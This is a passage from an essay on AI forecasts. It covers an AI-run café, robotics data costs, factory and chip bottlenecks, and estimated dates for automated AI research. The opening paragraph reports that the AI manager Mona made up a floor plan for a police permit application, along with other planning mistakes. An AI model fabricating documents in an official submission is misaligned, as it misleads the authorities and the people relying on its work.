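The café is particularly informative because its AI manager, Mona, had people to do the physical work. Mona hired two baristas and instructed them through a messaging app. It also found an electricity supplier and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. But it sometimes forgot to order food in time, made up a floor plan for the application, and bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them.

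The eggs might count as a failure to understand the physical world, though a café's need for a stove is the kind of fact that text teaches well. Most of the other mistakes came from poor planning and memory, or from making things up, and a better sense of how objects move would not have prevented them. So the mistakes look like better evidence for Hassabis's list than for Kurzweil's.

One café isn't much evidence, and as Wiblin says, most cafés that people open also fail. The models have also improved since July, when Wiblin said he was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. By November, Patel could point to hundreds of important results. AI may have improved at messy work too, but Wiblin complains that nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of task, so we can't tell whether the gap between them is growing or shrinking.

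Both mental and physical tasks can be clean or messy. Welding the same joint all day is physical but clean, while planning a café's menu is mental but messy. Clearing a stranger's dinner table is both physical and messy, which may be why it has proved such a hard test.

According to Wiblin, an important unknown is how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might produce good managers, and perhaps better robots. If it helps only a little, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain mediocre at running a shop. He also raises the possibility that original research requires an internal world model that language models aren't fully developing. In that case, the physical gap, or something like it, could slow the research that is supposed to close it.

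Wiblin also partly withdrew his argument from January that AI was becoming too expensive because models had to think for so much longer. He cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Even as the tasks got longer, having AI complete them cost about 3% of what it would cost to have a person do it. An AI could therefore think for roughly 30 times as long and still cost no more than a person. This weakens the objection that AGI will be too expensive to run, though the finding applies to software and not to physical hardware such as a robot's arms.

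He moved his own dates about a year earlier. He considers fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but still sees a real chance that the transition will last until the mid-2030s.

### Experiments, data and factories

Some parts of robotics can't go much faster, however clever the researchers are. Amodei made a similar point in his 2024 essay, which listed the speed of the outside world among the limits on his "country of geniuses". Suppose a better robot hand takes two years to develop, with one year for design and programming and one for making parts and running trials. If AI did the design and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take just over a year.

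AI might also reduce the number of trials, by choosing better ones or learning more from each. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* discusses the idea that superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience. Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. People learn to wash dishes without 100,000 years of practice, so learning from so little experience is possible. But nobody knows how soon human or AI researchers will discover how to make AI do it.

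Collecting the data by brute force may be more practical than it sounds, and it wouldn't require superintelligence. A hundred thousand robots working around the clock would collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in one year. At $20,000 each, the robots would cost $2 billion. Paying people $20 an hour to steer them all would cost about $17.5 billion (100,000 × 8,760 × $20). That is a lot for a robotics company, but Wiblin says AI companies may spend $600 billion on data centers and other capital in 2026.

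This approach might still fail. Making a hundred thousand humanoid robots would take about a year and a half at the current rate of production, and many would break. A million recordings of the same few chores would also be less useful than a million varied ones. And if Rodney Brooks is right about touch, recordings from robots without a sense of touch would lack the most important information. But the calculation suggests that the size of the data gap is a weaker reason to expect decades of delay than uncertainty about what to record.

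Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of chips, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. The second kind would delay the effects of AGI, but not AGI itself. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

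Kokotajlo's plan to convert car factories would help with this. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If half their factories switched to robots and made one for each car they used to make, they would produce about 45 million robots a year, slightly more than the 40 million needed to do a tenth of the world's work. But car factories have no machines for making delicate hands, and converting a factory in months would be very fast.

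Chips depend on factories too. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI companies have compensated by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do for much longer. He expects progress to slow after about 2030 if nobody has automated AI research by then.

Kurzweil's date depends as much on the order of events as on their speed. If Patel is right and AI matches the best AI researchers by 2028, it would have about a year before then to improve the robots, test them in real kitchens and bring down the price. That might be long enough to produce a robot that can clear a table, particularly since Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at human speed in 2027, but it is very unlikely to be long enough to put one in most homes.
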